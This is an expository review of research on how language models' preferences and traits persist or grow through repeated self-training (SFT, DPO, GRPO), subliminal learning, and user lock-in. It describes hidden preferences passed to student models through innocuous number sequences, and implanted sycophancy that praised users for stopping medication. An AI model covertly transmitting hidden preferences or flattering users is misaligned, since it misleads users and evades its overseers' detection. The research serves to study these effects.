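Keeping old data protects variety, but it doesn't prevent preferences from shifting. In Pólya's urn, no ball is ever permanently removed, so chance early draws continue to affect later ones. Real data can correct a preference only if they include the relevant choice, and they may not include one such as what to call a new project. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, 2025) found that GPT-2 moved steadily to the political right as it trained on its own text. The shift continued even when accumulating data, or one of two other measures, reduced model collapse.

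## Seven implanted traits under repeated fine-tuning

GPT-2's drift to the political right was a single tendency in a small, old model, so Roe and colleagues tested whether such growth is typical. They gave newer models one of seven traits, trained them repeatedly on their own outputs, and scored more than 1,000 of the resulting models. The traits usually persisted or faded. The main exception was a form of DPO in which each round continued from the model trained in the previous round.

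### The traits and the judge

| Trait | What a model with the trait does |
|---|---|
| Bliss | Answers in a mystical, highly emotional tone |
| Lucky | Promises that fortune will guide the user |
| Hopelessness | Doubts that it can give any useful advice |
| Sycophancy | Praises every plan, even replacing all one's books with rocks |
| Misalignment | Gives reckless advice, such as putting a whole bonus into one start-up |
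| Misanthropy | Expresses contempt for human nature |
| NVIDIA bear | Warns against buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia |

For each trait, a model answered 12 everyday questions, such as when to start a new project. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 100, once for the strength of the trait and once for coherence. Roe and colleagues took a weighted average of the possible scores, using the probability the judge gave each one as its weight. For example, if the judge gave 40 percent to a score of 75, 30 percent to 80 and 20 percent to 70, the result was about 75.6.

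A run counted as amplification if the trait scored at least 15 points higher in any round from the fourth onward than in the model that first received it. This threshold excludes most of the judge's noise, but it also excludes a rise from 60 to 70, and a trait that starts at 90 can't rise far enough to qualify. A run can also count because of a single unusually high round.

### Three training loops

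The SFT loop uses reinitialization:

1. Fine-tune the original model on a small set of examples that show the trait. Call the result the seed model.
2. Have the seed model answer open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on those answers.
4. Have the new model answer questions, and repeat from step 3.

The document loop has the same steps, but the models write free-form documents that continue neutral opening lines, such as a headline about a science competition. This imitates, on a very small scale, how a model's text might reach later models through the web. Roe and colleagues tested three traits this way: bliss, misalignment and NVIDIA bear.

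The DPO loop keeps the trained weights:

1. Pair each example of the trait, as the preferred response, with the original model's answer to the same prompt, as the rejected one. Train the original model on these pairs.
2. Collect new answers from the current model and from the original model.
3. Train the current model to prefer its own answers to the original model's.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the newly trained model.

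The newer model's answer always wins in this loop, so nobody judges the answers. Roe and colleagues meant this to represent users who consistently prefer the latest model. They tested four traits with this loop and also ran a version that restarted from the original model each round.

### Copying usually kept or lost the trait

With enough data, SFT maintained a trait without strengthening it. The bliss score stayed roughly level when each round used 250 or 1,000 answers, and in some runs it lasted for at least 20 rounds. The paper's title calls this result "idempotent", a term for an operation that has no further effect when repeated.

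Amplification appeared mainly with very little data. The lucky trait grew when the seed model had learned from 24 examples and each round used 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Hopelessness was just as erratic. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it rose from about 2 to between 83 and 99 with 14, 16 or 20 seed examples, but disappeared with other, similar numbers.

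One would expect such reversals if chance matters most in small samples, as it does in the calculation for fresh samples of Heron and Maple. But a smaller dataset also means less training, so a fresh copy may fail to relearn the trait. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

Document training amplified a trait in 12 of 270 trials: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA bear and two for misalignment. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per round but stayed level or decayed with 50. Some of these cases recurred when Roe and colleagues changed the learning rate or batch size, so they were not all due to chance.

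### Repeating the successful runs

Roe and colleagues repeated cases of SFT amplification with new random numbers. When they reused the seed model and redid only the later rounds, none of ten repeats reproduced one lucky case, and five of ten reproduced one sycophancy case. When they also retrained the seed model, no repeat reproduced either case. The next table covers all the repeats, including other settings for the same traits.

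| Trait | Amplified with the same seed model | Amplified with a retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, without restarting each round | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NVIDIA bear | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Some failures to repeat are to be expected, because a run chosen for its extreme result was probably lucky. The second column is also less reassuring than it looks, because a retrained seed model often lacked the trait altogether, so the later rounds had nothing to strengthen. Small changes in the number of seed examples had large effects. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples raised the seed model's score from about 5 to about 40, and two more took it past 80. The figure of 1 in 170 therefore mostly measures how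 hard it is to implant the trait again with so few examples.

The hopelessness results come closest to showing entrenchment. Two-thirds of the repeats from the same seed model amplified the trait, so what that model had learned still affected the outcome several rounds later, even though each round restarted from the original weights.

### Why continued DPO strengthened the trait

With DPO, bliss and lucky grew strongly when training continued from the previous model, in some runs until the trait could hardly get stronger. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment barely at all. Growth occurred across a wide range of settings, but restarting from the original model mostly prevented it. One restarted configuration with a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each round showed growth, but its scores stopped rising after the second round.

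Roe and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method uses the old answers. Copying loses some of the signal each time, and a fresh copy can at best match its predecessor. DPO pushes a model towards its predecessor's answers and away from the original model's, and if each round starts from the previous round's weights, the pushes add up.

A simple calculation shows how this could work for an arbitrary choice. Suppose the original model picks Heron and Maple equally often, and the current model picks Heron 55 percent of the time. Each training pair sets a preferred answer from the current model against a rejected answer from the original:

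- Heron beats Maple in 0.55 × 0.5 = 27.5 percent of pairs.
- Maple beats Heron in 0.45 × 0.5 = 22.5 percent of pairs.
- Both answers are the same in the other 50 percent, which teach nothing about the choice.

The net push towards Heron is 5 percentage points, which is the gap between the rates at which the two models pick it. If training raises Heron's share to 60 percent, the next push will be 10 points. In general, if the current model picks Heron with probability *p* and the original with probability *q*, the push is *p*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* − *q*.

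Suppose each round adds twice this gap to the log-odds of Heron, so a gap of 0.05 adds 0.10. The table compares the two versions of the loop.

| Rounds | Training continues from the last model | Training restarts from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| 5 | 81% | 50.2% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

If the current model started at 45 percent Heron, continued training would take it to 19 percent after five rounds. A chance preference therefore grows in whichever direction it started, which is characteristic of entrenchment. A restarted loop could also strengthen the preference if each round changed the log-odds by more than four times the gap, but the growth would level off, much as it did in the one exception Roe and colleagues found.

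This loop can make the more common answer less common. If the original model chose Heron 60 percent of the time and the current one 55 percent, five continued rounds would reduce Heron to about 25 percent, because DPO would enlarge the change since the original model.

Continued training alone is not enough to produce this growth. Roe and colleagues found no significant amplification when they kept training one model on its own documents without restarting, and for hopelessness under SFT, restarting made little difference. The growth also depends on the rule that the newer answer always wins. If both answers came from the current model and an indifferent rater chose between them, Heron and Maple would win equally often on average, so the preference would change only by chance.

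The lucky trait also grew reliably when Roe and colleagues took the rejected answers from the model two rounds back instead of from the original model. A developer who compares each new version only with a recent one could therefore strengthen a trait, provided the ratings favour the newer version.

### Amplified models often wrote worse

When copying strengthened a trait, the text usually deteriorated. The lucky model eventually produced little except luck-related emojis, which the judge scored as almost perfectly lucky. Hopeless models got stuck repeating apologies. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural deterrent, because a developer would notice a model that answers in emojis, and the model's text would make poor training data.

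Continued DPO did less damage. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, but sentences had become much shorter by the fourth round. Roe and colleagues also measured the *branching factor*, roughly how many plausible continuations a model has at each step. This number rose along with the lucky trait, so the model was not just repeating one phrase. It fell sharply in the three runs where coherence collapsed.

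Sycophancy is a more worrying exception. Some SFT runs strengthened it while the answers stayed fluent, and those models kept praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. The deterrent would probably be even weaker for an arbitrary preference, since a model can name every project Heron and still write well.

### Implanted traits and arbitrary choices

Roe and colleagues chose the traits and trained them into the models, so no model picked one at random. Most of the traits also aren't arbitrary. Reckless advice, for example, is worse than careful advice by any reasonable standard. The experiments show what happens to a tendency once a model has it, but not whether an accidental choice could create one.

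That difference could make an arbitrary preference either more or less likely to become entrenched. A strong trait affects nearly every answer, whereas a preference for Heron appears only when someone asks for a name, so whether it persists may depend more on chance. But the original model's training may also counteract a trait like misanthropy, while it need not counteract a preference between two acceptable names. An experiment could settle this by implanting opposite arbitrary preferences in copies of the same model and tracking both through repeated fine-tuning.

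The results also come from small datasets, single-turn questions and only two model families, Qwen3 and Llama 3, although the largest model had 70 billion parameters. Twelve questions can miss many ways of expressing a trait. The questions for the NVIDIA bear trait measured general caution rather than opinions about Nvidia, because Roe and colleagues thought such a narrow belief was unlikely to survive many rounds. A preference for one project name is at least as narrow, so by their reasoning it might fade.

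### Political and gender bias

The GPT-2 results look like a counterexample, since SFT alone strengthened a bias that nobody had implanted. Wang first fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. A classifier labelled 46.8 percent of GPT-2's articles right-leaning before any fine-tuning, 53.7 percent after fine-tuning on the news articles, and 67.6 percent after six further rounds on GPT-2's own text.

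One likely reason is that GPT-2 wrote these articles without random sampling, in effect at a temperature of zero, which enlarges small leads. Text quality also declined steadily, consistent with the pattern Roe and colleagues found.

The evidence is mixed on whether bias still grows when other measures prevent this decline in quality. In the balanced experiment, those measures worked against both the decline and the growth in bias. Mixing in 10 percent of the real articles each round left 41.9 percent of the output right-leaning after ten rounds, and keeping all earlier data left 42.7 percent. In a second experiment, GPT-2 was first trained only on centrist articles. Mixing in real articles then prevented the decline in quality, but the centrist share still rose from 72.9 to 88.2 percent. Those real articles were also all centrist, so they could do little to correct a lean towards the centre.

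Wang also looked for internal units whose weights changed along with the bias or the quality of the text. Of 9,216 units, 3,243 tracked bias, 1,033 tracked quality and 389 tracked both. Wang takes the small overlap as a sign that bias and declining quality have different causes. If the two sets were unrelated, chance would produce an overlap of about 364, so the result is consistent with separate mechanisms. This evidence is only correlational and doesn't show that any of these units caused the bias.

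Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, found growth in a newer but very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained it on about 28,000 professional biographies, then on biographies it wrote itself, for five rounds. Their main measure compares how often the model identifies the right occupation for men and for women, and a higher score means a larger gap. For the results in the table, the model either continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography or wrote a new one after seeing three real examples.

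| Training | Source of new text | Before | After 1 round | Highest | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted each round | Real openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Restarted each round | Three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Continued | Real openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continued | Three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 13.5 |

Restarting therefore didn't prevent the bias from growing. With real openings, though, most of that growth came in the first round, and the score then fluctuated without a clear trend. This looks more like a single increase that persisted than growth that compounded each round. One run with continued training reached the highest score, but in the other the gap almost returned to its starting value and the model's general knowledge deteriorated badly. Proskurina and colleagues describe the effect as stronger under continued training,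 which is true for the runs with real openings but not for the others.

In both studies, the models had the bias before they trained on their own text. Because the bias is part of the prior, it can return in every restarted copy, while an implanted trait can be passed on only through the new examples. This may be why these biases grew more readily than most of the seven traits.

### Preferences that travel through numbers

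So far, the training text has openly shown the tendency, but a preference can also pass through text that never mentions it. This is called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). The experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the numbers and train a "student" model on them, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may now say cats.

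Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. It generally requires the teacher and student to start from the same or closely matched models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which also slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers acquires a similar shift, and with it the love of cats. The same direction doesn't have the same meaning in a different model, so the preference doesn't transfer.

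This also explains why some preferences don't transfer. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals by adding the teacher's internal shift directly to an untrained copy of the model. For four of the animals, including rabbits and giraffes, neither the shift nor training on the numbers ever produced the preference in Qwen.

The effect is fragile. Most experiments with open models use LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. A setting called rank determines the add-on's size. Nief and colleagues found that Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the rate was 50.4 percent at rank 32, but only 1.0 percent at rank 2 and 10.3 percent at rank 512. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights. The rate at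 rank 32 also fell to 12.9 percent when they removed the standard opening instruction that had been present during training.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls. Each copy then wrote number sequences. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on those sequences and repeated the process for ten generations. The share of answers that mentioned an owl fell from 100 percent to 55.6 percent in the first generation and 21.1 percent in the tenth. The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers.

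After the first step, the preference shrank by about 10 percent per generation on average, and the declines became smaller over time. Vo and colleagues can't tell whether it would eventually disappear or settle at a low level. They selected two of the three chains because those chains' teachers produced unusually many usable sequences, so a typical chain might lose the preference sooner.

Testing only the model's answers could miss a preference that remains. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard opening instruction, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the direction produced by the owl training. Adding the tenth generation's shift to the original model made it mention owls in 18.9 percent of answers at the strongest setting, even without the opening instruction.

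These results weaken two possible safeguards against an arbitrary preference. Removing every mention of Heron from the training data might not remove the preference. Restarting from the same original model mostly stopped the growth under DPO, but it also provides the shared starting point that subliminal learning requires. The preference still decayed in the owl experiment, so restarting may weaken a preference without eliminating it.

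What the student acquires is less clear. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier studies used teachers that loved the animal being tested, so a student might have picked up the idea of an owl without liking owls. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference can strengthen a related preference in the student more than it strengthens that same preference. A model trained on numbers from a teacher that prefers Heron might therefore favour some other name.

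Models can also acquire a preference through scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students trained with GRPO only on their own outputs, and a judge with a hidden preference scored those outputs. Some students acquired the preference even though they saw no text from the judge. When the judge was a different model with the same preference, the experiment detected no transfer.

### When users close the loop

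The DPO loop assumed that people keep preferring the newest model's answers. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason they might. A model learns its users' views and repeats them back, which makes the users more confident. The next model learns from those more confident users. Users and models each treat the other as independent evidence, so they count the same opinion repeatedly.

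Their mathematical model has one AI system and *N* − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same quantity from noisy measurements. The AI gives each user's reported confidence a weight of *λ*₁, and each user gives the AI's a weight of *λ*₂. One unit of confidence that leaves the AI therefore comes back as

(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂.

If each circuit multiplies confidence by less than 1, the echoes die out and everyone eventually finds the right answer. If the factor is above 1, the echoes grow faster than new evidence arrives, and the group settles on a wrong answer. With 100 users and weights of 0.2 in both directions, the factor is 4. Early measurement errors are then repeated most, so the final belief depends heavily on chance at the start.

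The result assumes that people never realize they are hearing their own views. Qiu and colleagues also note that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, which would make the threshold harder to reach. The quantity in their model has a true value, but no measurement could show that Heron is the right name. With arbitrary preferences, people might similarly come to like whatever names the model keeps suggesting, then rate those names more highly.

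Qiu and colleagues simulated the loop with 100 language-model agents, which repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had learned its views from the agents. On all four topics tested, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. The agents had instructions to update their views according to how much they trusted the authority, so the simulation shows that such a loop can produce this convergence but doesn't show that people behave this way.

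They also analysed about 740,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models. After each of three model updates, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages declined faster than before. But over the whole year, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. An analysis that followed the most active users found declines on all six measures after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

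Changes in who used the service, or what they used it for, could have produced the same patterns. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and suggest randomized experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for only some users. To test for entrenchment, such an experiment could randomly assign users to see mostly bird names or mostly tree names, then check which kind they rate higher and whether a model trained on those ratings favors the same kind.

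## Reinforcement learning when several answers are equally good

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a standard way to train reasoning models, uses programs that check whether code runs or a sum is right. Unlike users who rate a chatbot's answers, these programs cannot come to share the model's preferences. However, RLVR with GRPO often strengthens a model's preference for one correct answer over another, even though the checker scores all correct answers the same.

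### A reward that ignores the split

Suppose a checker gives a project name 1 point if it is short, pronounceable and unused, and 0 points otherwise. A model answers Heron 40 percent of the time, Maple 30 percent, and an unusable name the other 30 percent. Training is meant to maximize the average reward, which is the probability of a usable name. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that this probability is 100 percent whether the model always answers Heron, always answers Maple or alternates between them. Because the average reward is the same in all three cases, the details of training determine which one results.

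In GRPO, an answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If six of eight names are usable, each usable name has an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.43 ≈ 0.58, and each unusable one has an advantage of about −1.73. One Heron therefore gets as much credit as one Maple, because both names are usable.

### How a small lead grows

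Lochab and colleagues describe a cycle of four steps:

1. Sampling: the model produces the more probable answer more often. A group of eight contains 3.2 Herons and 2.4 Maples on average.
2. Reinforcement: each usable sample raises the score of its name by the same amount, so Heron's score rises more in total.
3. Divergence: Heron's lead grows, which makes the next group more uneven.
4. Loss: Maple becomes so rare that most groups don't include it, and it loses probability to the names that training does reinforce.

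For two correct answers with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, they give the expected effect of one update as

expected change in ln(*p*₁/*p*₂) = *η* × *A*⁺ × *K* × (*p*₁ − *p*₂),

where *η* is the learning rate, *A*⁺ is the advantage of a correct answer and *K* is the group size. If *η* × *A*⁺ is 0.05, the change for Heron and Maple is 0.05 × 8 × (0.40 − 0.30) = 0.04. The ratio of Heron to Maple rises from 1.33 to about 1.39.

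Maple outnumbers Heron in about 29 percent of such groups, and those updates favour Maple. So Heron's lead grows only on average, but the average update favours Heron more strongly as the lead widens.

Lochab and colleagues call the final loss irreversible, which is a little too strong. A name that has fallen to 1 percent still earns full credit in the roughly 8 percent of groups that include it, but it is unlikely to recover because the common names gain in far more groups. They also compare the process to Pólya's urn, but each colour's expected share stays the same in the urn, whereas GRPO's updates increase the expected lead.

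### A winner decided by chance

To watch the cycle directly, Lochab and colleagues built a tiny policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. Each output had its own adjustable score, so they could calculate every probability exactly. They trained it with GRPO from three starting points, with five runs of 300 steps from each.

| Starting shares among the three correct outputs | Winner in the five runs |
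|---|---|
| 57%, 29%, 14% | The first output every time |
| 41%, 32%, 27% | The first output every time |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | The first output three times, each of the others once |

The policy learned to avoid the wrong outputs in every case, and one correct output came to dominate, though not completely. In the runs that started at 41 percent, the final outputs were about as varied as they would be if the dominant one had a 91 percent share.

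Starting the three outputs with equal probability produced the clearest case of entrenchment so far. They also earned the same reward, so only chance in sampling could separate them, and training made the result last. Lochab and colleagues attribute each win to the winning output's overrepresentation in the first group. However, later groups could have overturned such a small lead, so the chance imbalance that decided the winner may have come somewhat later.

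### Whether training stops in time

When every answer in a group is correct, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and GRPO changes nothing. This limits the cycle, so a model that stops making mistakes early enough might keep both names.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO as a flow of probability between types of answer. In its equations, competition among correct answers slows as errors disappear. But the last errors disappear so slowly that, with unlimited training, the correct answer that started with the largest share still ends up with all the probability.

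Real training ends before the takeover is complete, but the equations also imply how far it has gone when errors fall to a given level. The table shows Heron's share of the usable names at different error levels, starting from 40 percent Heron, 30 percent Maple and 30 percent unusable names.

| Unusable names remaining | If they are all the same name | If they are spread over very many names |
|---|---|---|
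| 30% (start) | 57% | 57% |
| 10% | 61% | 72% |
| 1% | 72% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 99.6% |

Scattered errors take longer to remove because each one is rare, and Heron keeps gaining in the meantime. The learning rate and group size affect how long this takes, but they don't change the figures if each update is small. The calculation also leaves out random variation in sampling, which could speed up Heron's gains or reverse them.

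So the brake can preserve a mixture only if the model makes few kinds of mistake or training stops early. Lochab and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Plyusov and colleagues that found concentration was strongest on easy prompts, although by this calculation those prompts should be the safest. Updates from other prompts may partly explain the discrepancy.

### What shared weights change

A language model uses the same weights to produce every answer, so reinforcing one answer also changes the probability of others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) measure this in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* by comparing the weight changes that would make each of two solutions more likely. If the changes point in similar directions, reinforcing one solution also makes the other more likely.

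They tested this on correct solutions that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote for maths problems. Solutions raised each other's probability much more when they used the same method. Solutions that used different methods had little effect on each other's probability or lowered it. A whole method can therefore become more or less common, even though the model rarely writes the same solution twice.

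Shared weights can also keep a model's preferences shifting on a project after it has learned to give only usable names there. The model may still make mistakes on other projects. If reinforcing bird names for those projects makes bird names more likely in general, Maple keeps becoming less likely on the first project too. Maple could become more likely again if the other projects happened to reinforce tree names.

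Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found evidence of such spillover. They trained a model on maths with GRPO and measured its *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads probability over many options. Entropy fell most on prompts like those in training, but also fell on other kinds. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar effect, the "transfer of diversity degradation", in which a model's answers become less varied on solved problems and then on unsolved ones too.

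### Disagreement about the cause

Lochab and colleagues attribute mode collapse to the combination of uneven sampling and a reward that scores the answers equally. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it can happen without uneven sampling. In their equations, maximizing average reward multiplies each answer's update by its current probability, so any lead grows even with perfect exploration and no noise.

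In one example, two destinations in a grid earn the same reward, but 35 paths lead to one and only 7 to the other. An agent trained with GRPO reached both early in training but ended up going to the one with more paths nearly every time. This preference was arbitrary as far as the reward was concerned, but it came from the layout of the grid, not from luck. A model could similarly favour a name because more of its usual lines of reasoning lead to it.

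For two correct answers, their equation has the same form as Lochab and colleagues'. If both answers start with equal probability, the equation keeps them equal, so sampling luck is still needed to explain why one arbitrarily wins.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, study training with a *KL penalty*, which discourages the model from moving far from its original policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the best policy under this penalty. Each answer's new probability is proportional to

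original probability × exp(reward / *β*),

where *β* is the strength of the penalty. With *β* at 0.5, Heron rises from 40 to 54 percent, Maple rises from 30 to about 41, and unusable names fall from 30 to about 5. Heron gains more percentage points, which Gai and colleagues call reinforcement bias. But the ratio of Heron to Maple is still 4 to 3, so the penalty has maintained the preference.

The ratio does change if the training samples happen not to include Maple, because training then treats Maple as if its reward were zero. Gai and colleagues prove that this selection bias favours answers that were more probable to begin with. Chance therefore affects the result here too, but mostly for rare answers.

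Rad and colleagues help settle the disagreement by studying a different update rule, the natural gradient, which takes into account how changes in a model's scores affect its probabilities. Under this rule, the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded answers stays the same on average, and only sampling noise changes it. Since the objective is the same, the growth comes from that objective together with the usual way of updating the model. Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable whenever a model maximizes average reward is too strong.

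### Evidence from real language models

Most experiments measure variety indirectly, by counting the problems that a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. In a comparison by Gai and colleagues, a model trained with GRPO beat its original version by 9.5 percentage points with one attempt per problem. It still led by 5.1 points with 1,024 attempts, but trailed by 3.8 points with 8,192. Training had apparently made the model very unlikely to produce some correct solutions.

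*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier work by Yue and colleagues, and warns that a model given thousands of attempts can get some short answers right by chance. As in Apple's study of self-distillation, the measure also can't detect a shift between two equally good methods.

*Echo Chamber* (2025) examines more directly which option survives. It trained a 150-million-parameter model on three collections of maths solutions, each with its own format, and then applied reinforcement learning. Within the first pass through the training data, nearly all the model's answers used one collection's format. A stronger KL penalty preserved some of the other formats. But accuracy rose most as that one format took over, so it may simply have worked better for this model.

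Some of the sameness in models' answers appears before reinforcement learning begins. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) compared answers to 100 prompts after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, different samples from the same model already read like paraphrases of one another, and DPO and RLVR made them only slightly more similar. Fine-tuning could have caused this sameness or revealed what pretraining had already produced. A researcher who examines only the finished model could attribute it to the wrong stage.

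A model can also become more accurate without losing variety. Jin and colleagues added a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its level before training. Accuracy on a set of competition problems kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus.

### Rewarding the neglected answers

Lochab and colleagues propose a uniformity penalty, which lowers a model's score when its correct answers are unevenly distributed. In practice, it shifts some credit from common correct answers to rare ones.

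Suppose the model picks Heron four times as often as Maple, and a group contains four Herons, one Maple and some unusable names. GRPO gives each usable name 20 percent of the credit. With the penalty at a strength of 0.2, which Lochab and colleagues used for their smallest model, each Heron gets 18.5 percent and the Maple gets 26 percent. The Herons together still get 74 percent, so in the simple setting with a separate score for each name, Heron's lead would still grow, but a fifth more slowly. The penalty can't restore Maple in a group where every name is usable, because there is no credit to share.

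It nonetheless improved results in real models. The next table shows the share of problems solved, averaged over five maths benchmarks.

| Model | One attempt, GRPO | One attempt, with penalty | 64 attempts, GRPO | 64 attempts, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

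The models solved 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points more problems within 64 attempts, though the smallest model solved 2 points fewer on the first attempt. Correct solutions also became more varied. The share of mathematical expressions that appeared in only one of a problem's correct solutions rose from 18.2 to 21.5 percent on average. But the method weights each response by the probability of its exact text, so some of the added variety may be in the wording rather than in how the problems were solved.

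Sinha and colleagues instead divide each answer's reward by its frequency in the group. In a group with four Herons, two Maples and two unusable names, each Heron gets a reward of 1 / (4/8) = 2 and each Maple gets 4. The average is 2, so Heron's advantage is zero and only Maple is reinforced. Unlike the uniformity penalty, this method also works when every name is usable. On three tasks with many valid answers, the method raised the share of those answers that the trained model produced from 16 to 44 percent, from 32 to 90 and from 10 to 61.

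Other remedies are less precise. An entropy bonus rewards all variety, even among wrong answers, and in a small experiment by Lochab and colleagues, a stronger bonus produced more errors. Gai and colleagues avoid this problem by rewarding unlikely answers only when they are correct. Their trained model was still 1.6 points ahead of the original model at 8,192 attempts.

Adding a reward for differences within a group of answers can also fail. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) proves that with groups of two, such a reward has no lasting effect, and the model still converges on the single best answer. Two different good answers both score exactly the group's average, as do two copies of the same answer, so GRPO treats both cases the same. With groups of eight and a reward that compares answers in pairs, about 43 percent of the intended effect remains.

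A KL penalty tends to preserve a preference that already exists, while Sinha and colleagues' method is designed to remove it, wherever it came from.

### When losing the alternatives is harmless

A team that needs only one usable name loses nothing if the model always suggests Heron. In tasks with few solutions, variety can even be a distraction. Gai and colleagues counted the correct solutions to four kinds of problems, then measured how an entropy bonus changed success within eight attempts.

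| Task | Average number of correct solutions | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Maths problems | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown number puzzles, easier version | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown number puzzles | 15.7 | +3.4% |

Alternatives become valuable when circumstances change. If another company registers Heron as a trademark, a model that gives that name 99 percent of the time will almost always fail, while one that splits its answers evenly between Heron and another name will fail half the time. Lochab and colleagues prove that an even split gives the best guarantee when nobody knows which answers will stop working. Losing alternatives also matters when many people ask the same question and need different answers, as companies do when they name products.

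Huang and colleagues argue that when a model loses strategies, its accuracy eventually falls too. In their experiments, accuracy improved for a long time and then dropped abruptly, in two model families and with five training methods. They propose that a model needs several strategies to solve varied problems, and report gains of up to 13.4 points from a method that keeps the strategies in balance. This supports preserving strategies with different strengths, but it doesn't apply to Heron and Maple, because a model that loses one of two equivalent names can still name projects.

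### When the model rewards itself

A checker needs a correct answer or a test, and many tasks have neither. Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a majority vote instead. The model answers a question many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the most common one.

When the majority answer is rewarded, equally good answers no longer receive equal rewards. Suppose a model prefers Heron to Maple 60–40 and produces 32 names. Heron wins the vote about 84 percent of the time and Maple about 9 percent, with ties in the rest. Each vote rewards one name and penalizes the other, even though both are usable. The updates stop only when every answer is the same, whereas with a correctness checker they stop once every answer is correct. A model that starts at exactly 50–50 will also come to favor one name, because the first votes will give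 one of them a lead.

Developers mostly use the method in maths, where the vote usually compares only final answers. Two valid routes to the same result both earn the reward, so training affects the choice between them in the same way as it would with an ordinary checker.

Majority voting does more damage when the majority is wrong. *TRUER* (2026) gives the example of 32 responses, of which 18 share one wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 are wrong in other ways. Majority voting rewards the 18, and GRPO then makes the correct answer less likely. Discarding a wrong majority may leave nothing to learn from, so *TRUER* argues that a good correction must also find and reward the right answer.

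Rad and colleagues analyze such errors by subtracting the probability that a grader rewards a wrong answer from the probability that it rewards a correct one. They show that grading errors only slow learning if the difference is positive, but that the model gets steadily worse if it is negative. They confirmed this reversal by adding artificial errors to the grading of Python programs. In the example from *TRUER*, the vote rewards none of the correct answers and 18 of the 22 wrong ones, so the difference is about −0.82. Voting therefore works when the model is already usually right, and otherwise reinforces whichever answer the model gives most often.

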